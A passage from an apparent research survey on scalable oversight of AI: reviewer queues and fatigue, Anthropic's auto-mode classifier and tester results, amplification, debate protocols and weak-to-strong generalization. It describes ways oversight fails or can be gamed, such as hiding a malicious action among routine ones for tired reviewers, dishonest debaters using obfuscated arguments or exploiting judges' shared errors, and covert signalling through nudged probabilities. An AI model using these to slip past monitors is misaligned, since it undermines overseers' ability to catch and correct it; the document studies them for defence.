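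$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u}\cdot\frac{1+v^2}{2}\cdot m.$$

With half-hour reviews and $v = 1$, the wait is half an hour when the team is at 50% of capacity, two hours at 80% and nine and a half hours at 95%. If agents can't wait longer than two hours, the team can use only 80% of its capacity. A team with capacity for five times its current load can then handle only four times that load. If load doubles yearly, it reaches that limit in 2.0 years instead of 2.3.

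Letting AI do more of the work relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing drafts and repairing the errors that slip through takes less human time, on average, than doing the tasks by hand. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts have errors that take over two hours to fix, so the average task takes 51 minutes of human time. Their formula implies that a team with 10% more work than it can handle would need to send at least 61% of its tasks to AI. With 20% too much work, even sending every task would not be enough. The occasional long repairs also make the queue less predictable, and in this example AI assistance lengthens the average wait unless the team is already above about 76% of capacity.

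### Reviewer fatigue

So far an hour of review has been worth the same at any point in the day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for a common arrangement in which an automated guard scores each action of a coding agent and escalates the risky ones to a person. The person's chance of judging a dangerous action correctly after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\,\ell-\ell_0)\big).$$

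With $\ell_0 = 25$, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points per review until reaching 20%.

Turan ran this model on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. Escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating every action let 57% through, because the reviewer had used up attention on harmless cases. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among 50 routine ones. Under a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time.

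This result comes from a model, not a human study, and Turan states that the effect follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The effect also depends on the order of the cases. In this model an extra review never undoes an earlier one, so a reviewer who took the riskiest cases first could add safe ones at the end without letting any more danger through. But low latency conflicts with good ordering, because agents that need approval to continue can't wait for someone to sort their requests.

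Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), whose *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* trains a system to decide which cases to send to a person, based on how many that person has already handled. The reviewers in that paper improve briefly before they tire, but they are also simulated.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

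The decline fits Turan's fatigue model, but in that model a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Sending them fewer requests could therefore have prevented only a small share of these misses. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with nothing at risk for them, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval as the default. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents. The difference suggests that people engage more when they review larger decisions, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

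### Reviewing decisions instead of changes

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* builds its proposal on that kind of shift, from individual changes to the recorded decisions behind them. It starts with a model of changes that rest on stale knowledge, meaning a recorded fact whose source has changed since anyone last verified it. Suppose agents make $r$ changes a week, a share $q$ of which rest on stale facts. People can read $K$ changes and catch a fraction $d$ of the stale ones they read. Once $r$ exceeds $K$, the number that escape is

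$$E = q\,(r - dK).$$

The paper's illustrative example assumes that agents consult five facts per change and that 5% of facts are stale, so $q$ is about 23%. It also assumes that a reader has an 80% chance of noticing a stale change. If people can read 100 changes a week and agents make 100, between four and five stale changes escape. If agents make 1,000, about 208 escape, a 46-fold increase from a tenfold rise in output. An automatic check that covers every change and catches 90% of the stale ones would reduce this to about 23. Also cutting the share of stale facts to 1% would reduce it to about 5, close to the original level. But the automatic check relies on the same records, so it can't catch a stale fact that nobody has flagged.

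According to the paper, governance scales with capability if five conditions hold as capability rises. Governing each change must take less effort as changes become more frequent, or people will skip it under pressure. Coverage must expand with the scope of the agents' work. Every governed fact must have a recorded source, and someone or something must check for stale facts before work begins. People must keep the final say over decisions and contracts. The process must improve with experience, but no agent session may write the rules for the next one.

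The condition on human workload is the most doubtful. The paper predicts that the number of decisions will grow much more slowly than the number of changes, but warnings about stale facts, which people must resolve, may grow as fast as the changes that trigger them. The paper proposes counting the human minutes spent on governance as the number of changes grows. If the minutes rise in proportion, or fall only because people skip the work, the approach fails. Nobody has run this test, and the paper reports no measured effect of its own system.

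### Sampling, triage and machine-checkable work

The number of actions a reviewer must sample to estimate how often AI systems misbehave depends almost entirely on the precision required, not on how many actions the systems take. When reviewers who recognise every failure find none in a random sample of 3,000 actions, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, whether the systems took a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million. But that rate allows up to 100 failures in the first case and 100,000 in the second. To keep the same limit on the number of failures, reviewers have to increase the sample as the volume grows. Sampling also rarely stops a particular bad action. Someone who reads a random 1% of actions has a 1% chance of seeing a single catastrophic one, and there would have to be about 300 such actions for that person to have a 95% chance of seeing at least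 one.

Triage sends risky cases to people and lets software handle the rest, but the software misclassifies some cases. The system in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* allows read-only actions and edits that version control can undo, and a classifier judges most other actions. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had exceeded what users authorised, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic warns that the system does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, though its later experiment suggests that few people review carefully.

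In the load model, sending only 5% of cases to people cuts their load twentyfold, but if the load doubles yearly, it returns to its original level after 4.3 years. To keep it constant after that, the share of cases that people see would have to halve every year. Overloaded reviewers tend to lower this share themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the more delay a queue causes, the higher the risk of error must be before checking a draft is worthwhile. In one simulation, making risky drafts more common raised this threshold from 11% to 33%, so reviewers passed drafts unread that had nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

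People can test an AI verifier on planted errors without rechecking each verdict, and they need to repeat the test when the verifier or the overseen system changes, not for every action. Naito objects that an AI verifier needs verification too, which returns the work to people, but this overstates how much work they would have. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing human reviewers with planted errors too. Such tests measure performance only on the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant, and a more capable system may fail in other ways.

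Human review capacity matters least for work that a machine can check exactly, such as a formal proof, so Naito leaves this work out of the model. But these checks cover only what someone has specified. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that speeds up a shop's website by storing prices in customers' browsers. The change passes every test, but the project had already rejected that design for reasons recorded elsewhere. If machines took over 90% of the review load and the remaining 10% still doubled every year, the human load would return to its original level in 3.3 years. The reduction would last indefinitely only if the work that needs human judgement grew no faster than the supply of reviewers.

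## Debate and recursive oversight: how the judge's effort grows with the task

Naito's workload model depends on how many hours each review takes, and nobody has measured how that number changes as AI systems take on larger tasks. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and communication problems require, makes the question more precise. If an AI system does a task in $T$ steps, how fast must the judge's work grow with $T$? A judge who rereads every step does work proportional to $T$. If the work grows only with the logarithm of $T$, each doubling of $T$ adds the same small amount of work.

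To apply the theory, researchers treat the task as a computation and human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. They measure how long the judge works, how much of the record the judge reads and how many questions the oracle answers.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

The two 2018 schemes for improving overseers along with the systems they oversee both rely on breaking hard tasks into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, train a model $X$ to answer questions with the help of a person, running four processes at once:

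1. The person takes a question, writes a subquestion, gets $X$'s answer to it, repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with copies of $X$, answers many more questions.
4. $X$ trains to give the resulting answers directly, without subquestions.

At first $X$ answers at random, so the person does all the work. Once $X$ has learned the easy answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, $X$ learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. With three subquestions per question, ten cycles correspond to a tree with about 59,000 questions at the bottom, but the person only ever has to ask three questions and combine the answers.

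The method assumes that someone coordinating several copies of $X$ can do better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. For instance, a person comparing two designs for a transit system could ask the copies about cost, usefulness and risk, and split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a small network. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. A hand-written program played the part of the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

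*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. A user first rates the behaviour of a simple agent, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent is trained to score well. Agents trained this way then help the user evaluate a more capable agent, which can help evaluate the next. To judge a novel, for example, the user might have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level.

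The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), it also depends on whether the feedback makes the reward model accurate enough, and on whether people can detect deception in both the reward model and the agent.

### How errors compound with depth

Both schemes keep the person's effort per step roughly constant, but larger tasks need more steps, and each step can go wrong. Suppose a question splits into two subquestions, each of those into two more, and so on for $d$ levels. Including the simple questions at the bottom, the tree has $2^{d+1}-1$ steps. If one wrong step anywhere spoils the final answer, and each step is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, then the final answer is right with probability

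$$p^{\,2^{d+1}-1}.$$

| Levels | Steps | Chance of a right answer if each step is 99% reliable | Error rate per step that allows a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 86% | 1 in 143 |
| 6 | 127 | 28% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10 | 2,047 | about one in a billion | 1 in 19,400 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | practically zero | 1 in 20 million |

Each extra level doubles the number of steps, which halves the error rate the overseer can tolerate. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild version of this in their toy problems. A person working with copies of $X$ was slightly less accurate at each depth than $X$ was one level down, because the combination needed several correct answers at once.

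Redundancy can stop errors from compounding. Suppose three copies of the model answer each subquestion, make mistakes independently, and decide by majority vote. With a 1% error rate per step, the error at the top then stays at about 1.1% however deep the tree is, because two of the three copies rarely fail together. But copies of the same model may well share mistakes. If half of each copy's mistakes are shared by all three, the error grows with depth again.

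### Debate with unlimited debaters

Debate requires the judge to follow only one path through the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to the passport, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather.

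Irving and colleagues study how much a debate can settle by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP, a class that includes P and probably much more. Each further exchange of arguments may extend this to harder problems. They prove that with polynomially many exchanges and optimal play by both debaters, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that gets the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

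Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below a trillion. She states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which together determine her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks it. The judge does about 40 small sums and one primality test instead of testing a trillion numbers.

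Amplification is similar in power to debate in theory, since polynomially deep recursion also defines PSPACE, but debate can be shallower. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two rounds of debate are enough to find the best one, however many there are, while an amplification tree needs more levels as the number grows.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes mistakes. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

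### Obfuscated arguments

Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted to win the prime-counting debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can exploit this requirement by splitting an easy question into subquestions that neither side can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor it on an ordinary computer.

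Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one range does, but neither knows which. If Bob can only guess, he has about a one-in-ten chance of picking the right range, and about a one-in-a-million chance of picking correctly through six rounds of subdivision. Arguments like this, with a flaw that neither debater can locate, also arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

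The judge's work stays small, but the work the honest debater must do to win grows extremely fast. A theorem about how oversight scales must therefore bound the honest debater's work as well as the judge's.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits both. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob rechecks them and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. For a task of $T$ steps, an honest debater needs time of order $T\log T$ to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge puts to human judgement doesn't grow with $T$.

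A second theorem gives an exact limit on how much of the record the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a problem $f$, or DQC, as the smallest number of bits that a judge can read and still always decide correctly. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates computes $f$, then

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

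The proof uses cross-examination. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one, such as the AND of its inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or writes the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then reads three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and the output Alice claimed for it. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Alice loses. Bob can also win by pointing out that Alice's record ends in the answer she was arguing against.

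A false final answer always leaves at least one gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. Take a circuit with inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 computes the AND of the first two inputs, gate 2 computes the OR of the last two, and gate 3 computes the AND of those results. All three outputs should be 1, but Alice wants the last one to be 0. If she changes only gate 3's output, it doesn't match that gate's inputs, which are both 1. If she also changes gate 2's output to 0, gate 3 is consistent, but gate 2 is not, because the OR of 0 and 1 is 1. In any circuit, the earliest gate with a wrong output has correct inputs, so its output can't match them. Bob can find that gate by recomputing the circuit once.

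Identifying one gate among a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads at most about 23 bits. A computation a million times larger, with a trillion gates, raises that limit by 20 bits, to about 43.

In general, the judge's reading can't grow more slowly than this. A judge who chooses each bit to read based on the earlier ones can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different places with $\ell$ reads. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge therefore needs at least about $\log_2 n$ reads, and choosing at random saves at most about three reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the cross-examination argument to essentially everything in PSPACE, where the number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

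These results treat the debaters as all-powerful and the task as an exact calculation without human judgement. The 2023 paper does allow for judgement, and for people disagreeing. Suppose an AI system is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and must exclude any with clear flaws. For each study, Alice estimates the probability that a human rater would call it flawed. If she says 75% and Bob disputes it, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins the debate if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

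Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore requires the task to be $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements the judge needs is then proportional to $K^2$, so debate saves work only when $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. In the worst case $K$ is proportional to $T$, and debate saves no work.

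Even when $K$ is constant, the number of judgements can be very large. With $K = 1$, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter proof could presumably reduce that figure, but the growth rate alone doesn't show whether the initial number of judgements is feasible.

The larger drawback is the requirement to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any criticism. Very capable systems may reach some conclusions for which there is no argument of practical length that people could check, and the 2023 paper does not resolve that case.

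### Arguments that tolerate small errors

Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten. She splits a claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each instead of identifying the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. She earns a reward if Bob's new estimates differ from his old ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

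This removes the benefit of obfuscation. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such round it is off by only 0.01, and her reward shrinks with the error.

Bob's vagueness could also defeat an honest argument, so the protocol works only for arguments that tolerate small errors. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. When the conclusion needs every one of $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ equals $q$. When it needs a majority of studies and two thirds support it, $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse it. (The original preprint defined stability incorrectly,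 which invalidated its main theorem. The 2026 version corrects the error.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate of $d$ rounds:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is $\rho$-stable, then by being honest she earns an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions, however powerful Bob is.
- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to $\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $\eta$ is as small as Bob's computing budget allows.

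Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers. Soundness holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol is more likely to reject a sound argument than to accept a false one.

However, Bob needs a lot of computation to get this guarantee. The number of queries he makes to Alice's model grows with $2^{3q}$ and with $1/\eta^2$. The first factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. $\eta$ has to be well below $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is already $1/4{,}096$ when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$.

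*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with sampling. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a claim Bob picks at random has more than a one-in-four chance of being false. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately.

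For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob solves an optimisation problem that gives both $\rho$ and the probability of picking each subclaim. His chance of following the error is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, so it is at least $\rho^{-d}$ over $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is one in 64, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. A full search would cover $99^3$ questions, or nearly a million.

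The sampling protocol works for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate gives guarantees on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy in the sampling protocol, whatever the other does, while Bob's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on Alice's. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better. If every way of splitting up the question has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at each level, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ queries.

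A second debater may be unnecessary when an argument tolerates enough errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI system prove its answer to a verifier. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work efficiently for every task that uses human judgement, since the answer might depend on every judgement being right. But if the result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements are wrong, random spot checks are enough. As with sampling agents' actions, the number of checks depends on the precision required and not on the size of the task. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, about 300 checks give 95% confidence. The full protocols also make the AI system commit to its record before it learns which parts the verifier will check.

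### What the theorems imply about rates

The table compares how much checking grows when a task goes from a million elementary steps to a trillion. The sampling rows are calculated for claims that each split into 99 subclaims, and they omit a small logarithmic factor.

| Way of checking | Growth in checking |
|---|---|
| Reread every step | 1,000,000-fold |
| Cross-examine a fully written record | less than twofold, from 23 bits to 43 |
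| Sample subclaims when $\rho = 4$ | about 65-fold |
| Sample subclaims when all must be true ($\rho = 99$) | 1,000,000-fold |
| Spot-check a task that tolerates a fixed share of errors | none |

The judge's effort can therefore grow far more slowly than the task, but how fast it grows depends at least as much on the structure of the argument as on the protocol. With cross-examination, the judge reads little even when every part of the argument must be true, because the debaters write and recheck a million times as many steps.

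Even if the judge's work per task grows slowly, the total also grows with the number of tasks. If tasks double in both size and number every year, then after ten years a judge who started at 23 bits per task reads 33, but there are 1,024 times as many tasks. The 2023 paper avoids this by using human judges only in training. Once the system is in use, people trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This removes most of the human workload if the honesty learned in training carries over to new tasks.

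These theorems also measure the task in steps and the judge's work in steps or bits, which gives a common scale that the growth models lacked. But task size is not the same as capability, because a system that becomes more persuasive can be harder to judge without taking more steps.

The important comparison of ability is now between the two debaters. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both, so that whenever Alice improves, Bob does too. In the notation of the opening section, this would raise $k$, the amount of oversight that comes with each unit of capability. Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that real debates will have two equally able debaters, at least one of whom is truthful. Using the same model addresses only part of that concern, because obfuscated arguments can make the liar's task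 easier than the honest debater's even when their abilities are equal.

### When the judge is a person

People make mistakes on the final question too. If the mistakes are random, asking several people and taking the majority answer reduces them. Irving and colleagues also suggest selecting better judges, training them, and identifying the kinds of question that people can't judge. They worry most about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already believes, which many judges may share.

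Shared mistakes are dangerous because a debater can look for them. Suppose people reliably give the wrong answer to 1% of simple questions. Judges would seem 99% accurate on a test of random questions. But an argument of 1,000 steps would contain about ten such questions on average, and Alice needs only one where the mistake favours her and lets her hide her false step. The 2023 paper lists as an open problem how to handle judges who err on a fixed set of questions, and the 2026 work on prover-estimator debate still leaves systematic human error to future protocols.

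The judge may also not understand the final question. This may not matter for formal reasoning, since a person can check that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what all the words mean. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to formal rules, and Irving and colleagues accept that debate may fail there. They argue that a successful lie could be disastrous, but that it would be acceptable for the debaters to admit honestly that they can't settle the question.

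Theorists defend the stability requirement by arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. This argument is reasonable for a review of medical studies, where the evidence overlaps, but less helpful for the claim that none of 10,000 code changes contains a backdoor, because a single backdoor makes that claim false. Many safety claims have this form, and their sensitivity is as high as it can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker, and note that programmers can make an argument about code more stable by adding overlapping tests. Neither remedy covers a danger that nobody has specified or thought to test for.

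A debate can reach a correct verdict and still let a debater convey information unrelated to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this problem in the protocol where Alice reports probabilities and wins a dispute if she is close enough. She can nudge each report slightly up or down to convey such information without noticeably reducing her chance of winning. Each nudge conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can limit this by checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, but doing so takes more work.

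## Weak-to-strong generalization: what a student gains over its teacher

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts before anyone trains a model on them. Another approach is to train a strong model on mediocre verdicts and hope that it will outperform them, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the overseer only needs to show it which task to perform.

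### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI, using small models in place of human overseers. For each task they trained three models:

1. The teacher is a small model trained on correct labels, which then labels new examples, with mistakes.
2. The student is a large pretrained model trained on the teacher's labels.
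3. The ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100%.

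Because PGR is a ratio, the same score can correspond to different shortfalls. At 50% recovery, a student is 5 points below its ceiling if the gap is 10 points, and 20 points below if the gap is 40. The score is also unreliable when the gap is small. With a gap of 2 points, an error of 1 point in measuring the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 50 percentage points.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

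The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Reward models predict which of two answers people will prefer. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

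| Task | Recovery with plain training on weak labels | As the student grew and the teacher stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | over 20% with the weakest teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | recovery rose |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% at small gaps | recovery fell |
| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | recovery stayed low |

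Reward modelling is closest of the three to how developers train assistants, and it has the worst result. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Some simple changes helped, though none worked on every task. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. For small students, it did slightly worse than plain training. In chess, passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 points.

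Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the experiment may be easier than overseeing a superhuman system. First, the student had little practice imitating small language models, whereas future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may easily reproduce a human overseer's mistakes. Second, the pretraining data included human writing about many of the test questions or similar ones. It may contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, which could make that knowledge harder to bring out. An experiment with image models partly answers the second concern, because the student did much better than its teacher even though it had never seen classification labels before the teacher's.

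### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student may be unable to copy its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher misjudges film reviews that contain the word "not". If the student's internal representation groups reviews by how much the writer liked the film, the student has no simple way to reproduce that mistake, so its best fit to the teacher's labels is more accurate than the labels themselves.

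Charikar and colleagues (2024), whose work *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises, relate the gain to misfit, which is how much the student still disagrees with the teacher after training. The connection comes from geometry. Let $f$ be the true function, $w$ the teacher's and $s$ the student's, and measure distances by mean squared difference. Suppose that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that it contains every average of its members, and that the set includes the truth. With enough labels, training finds the member closest to the teacher, and then

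$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|w-f\|^2 - \|s-w\|^2.$$

If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.10 (the misfit), the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student can match the teacher perfectly, the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

Large models can usually match small ones, so whether a student outperforms its teacher depends partly on the amount of training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that students larger than their teachers outperform them only when trained on a limited amount of teacher-labelled text. With more text, the student's error rises again until it equals the teacher's. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student can outperform its teacher at intermediate amounts of data even when both models can represent exactly the same functions.

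A student can also remove noise. Suppose a teacher has estimated 100 numbers from noisy data, with the same error in each, but only ten of them matter and the other 90 are really zero. A student that learns the ten strongest patterns in the teacher's answers and ignores the others removes 90% of the error. The teacher could have done the same by fitting its own data more cautiously.

### When the student's error falls at a faster rate

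In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study whether noise removal changes the long-run rate of improvement. In their model, the teacher and student are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training changes only the output weights. A ridge penalty discourages large weights. The teacher learns from $n$ examples with noisy but otherwise correct labels, and the student learns only from new examples that the teacher has labelled.

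The truth is a sum of components, which the networks pick up in order from strongest to weakest. Suppose that the networks are very wide and that the teacher's penalty lets it fit about $n^{z}$ components. Its error then has two parts:

$$\text{variance} \propto \frac{n^{z}}{n} = n^{-(1-z)}, \qquad \text{bias} \propto n^{-bz}.$$

Variance is the error from fitting noise, and it grows with the number of components per example. Bias is the error from the components left out, and $b$ reflects how fast the components shrink. A weak penalty means a large $z$, which gives low bias and high variance. The total error falls fastest when bias and variance fall at the same rate. This happens at $z = 1/(1+b)$, where the error is proportional to $n^{-b/(1+b)}$.

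A student that fits $n^{z_s}$ components, and has enough teacher-labelled examples, has variance proportional to $n^{-(1-z_s)}$ if $z_s$ is smaller than $z$. It has dropped the components in which the teacher fitted mostly noise. Its bias is proportional to $n^{-bz_s}$. The student's error therefore falls faster than the teacher's if the teacher's error is mostly variance and

$$\frac{1-z}{b} < z_s < z.$$

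Below the lower limit, the student leaves out too much of the truth. The table shows the effect of giving both models a thousand times as much data when $b = 2$.

| Components the teacher fits | Teacher's error falls to | Best student's error falls to |
|---|---|---|
| $n$, as many as it has examples | no improvement | 1/100 |
| $n^{0.8}$, too many | about 1/4 | 1/100 |
| $n^{1/3}$, the best number | 1/100 | 1/100 |
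| $n^{0.2}$, too few | about 1/16 | about 1/16 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where more data doesn't improve the teacher, yet a student that sees only its labels improves as fast as any method could from the original data. The third row shows the main limit. Wu and colleagues prove in general that no student trained only on a teacher's labels improves at a faster rate than a teacher with the best settings. Ildiz and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a stricter limit for linear regression without a ridge penalty, where teacher labels can lower the student's error but can't change the rate at which it falls as data grows.

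In the last row, the teacher left out components and the student has no way to find them. Narrow networks can be an exception. A teacher with few random features makes some errors because of its width, and a wider student can reduce these errors at a faster rate, even when the teacher was trained on noiseless labels. But this requires a fairly smooth target and a particular range of widths, penalties and sample sizes. It doesn't happen when both networks are very wide, or when the student has unlimited teacher-labelled data.

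Simulations matched the predicted rates closely. The general proof that the formula for the student's error is accurate doesn't cover every case, because its margin can be larger than the error itself. It is less clear how relevant the model is to oversight. In every case where the rate improves, the student's advantage comes from fitting fewer components than the teacher, which isn't what people usually mean by a stronger model.

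The result is still somewhat relevant to human overseers, because nobody can retune a person like a ridge penalty. A cautious student could remove much of the reviewers' error if it is mostly random noise, as opposed to bias, where reviewers all miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues expect bias to dominate when AI systems do alignment research, because training pressure concentrates the systems' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

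### A limit set by the square of the teacher's error

In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied a teacher with no noise at all. It learns from unlimited correct data and does as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the teacher's answers, but stops early. (This doesn't contradict the limit above, because there the best settings include enough width.)

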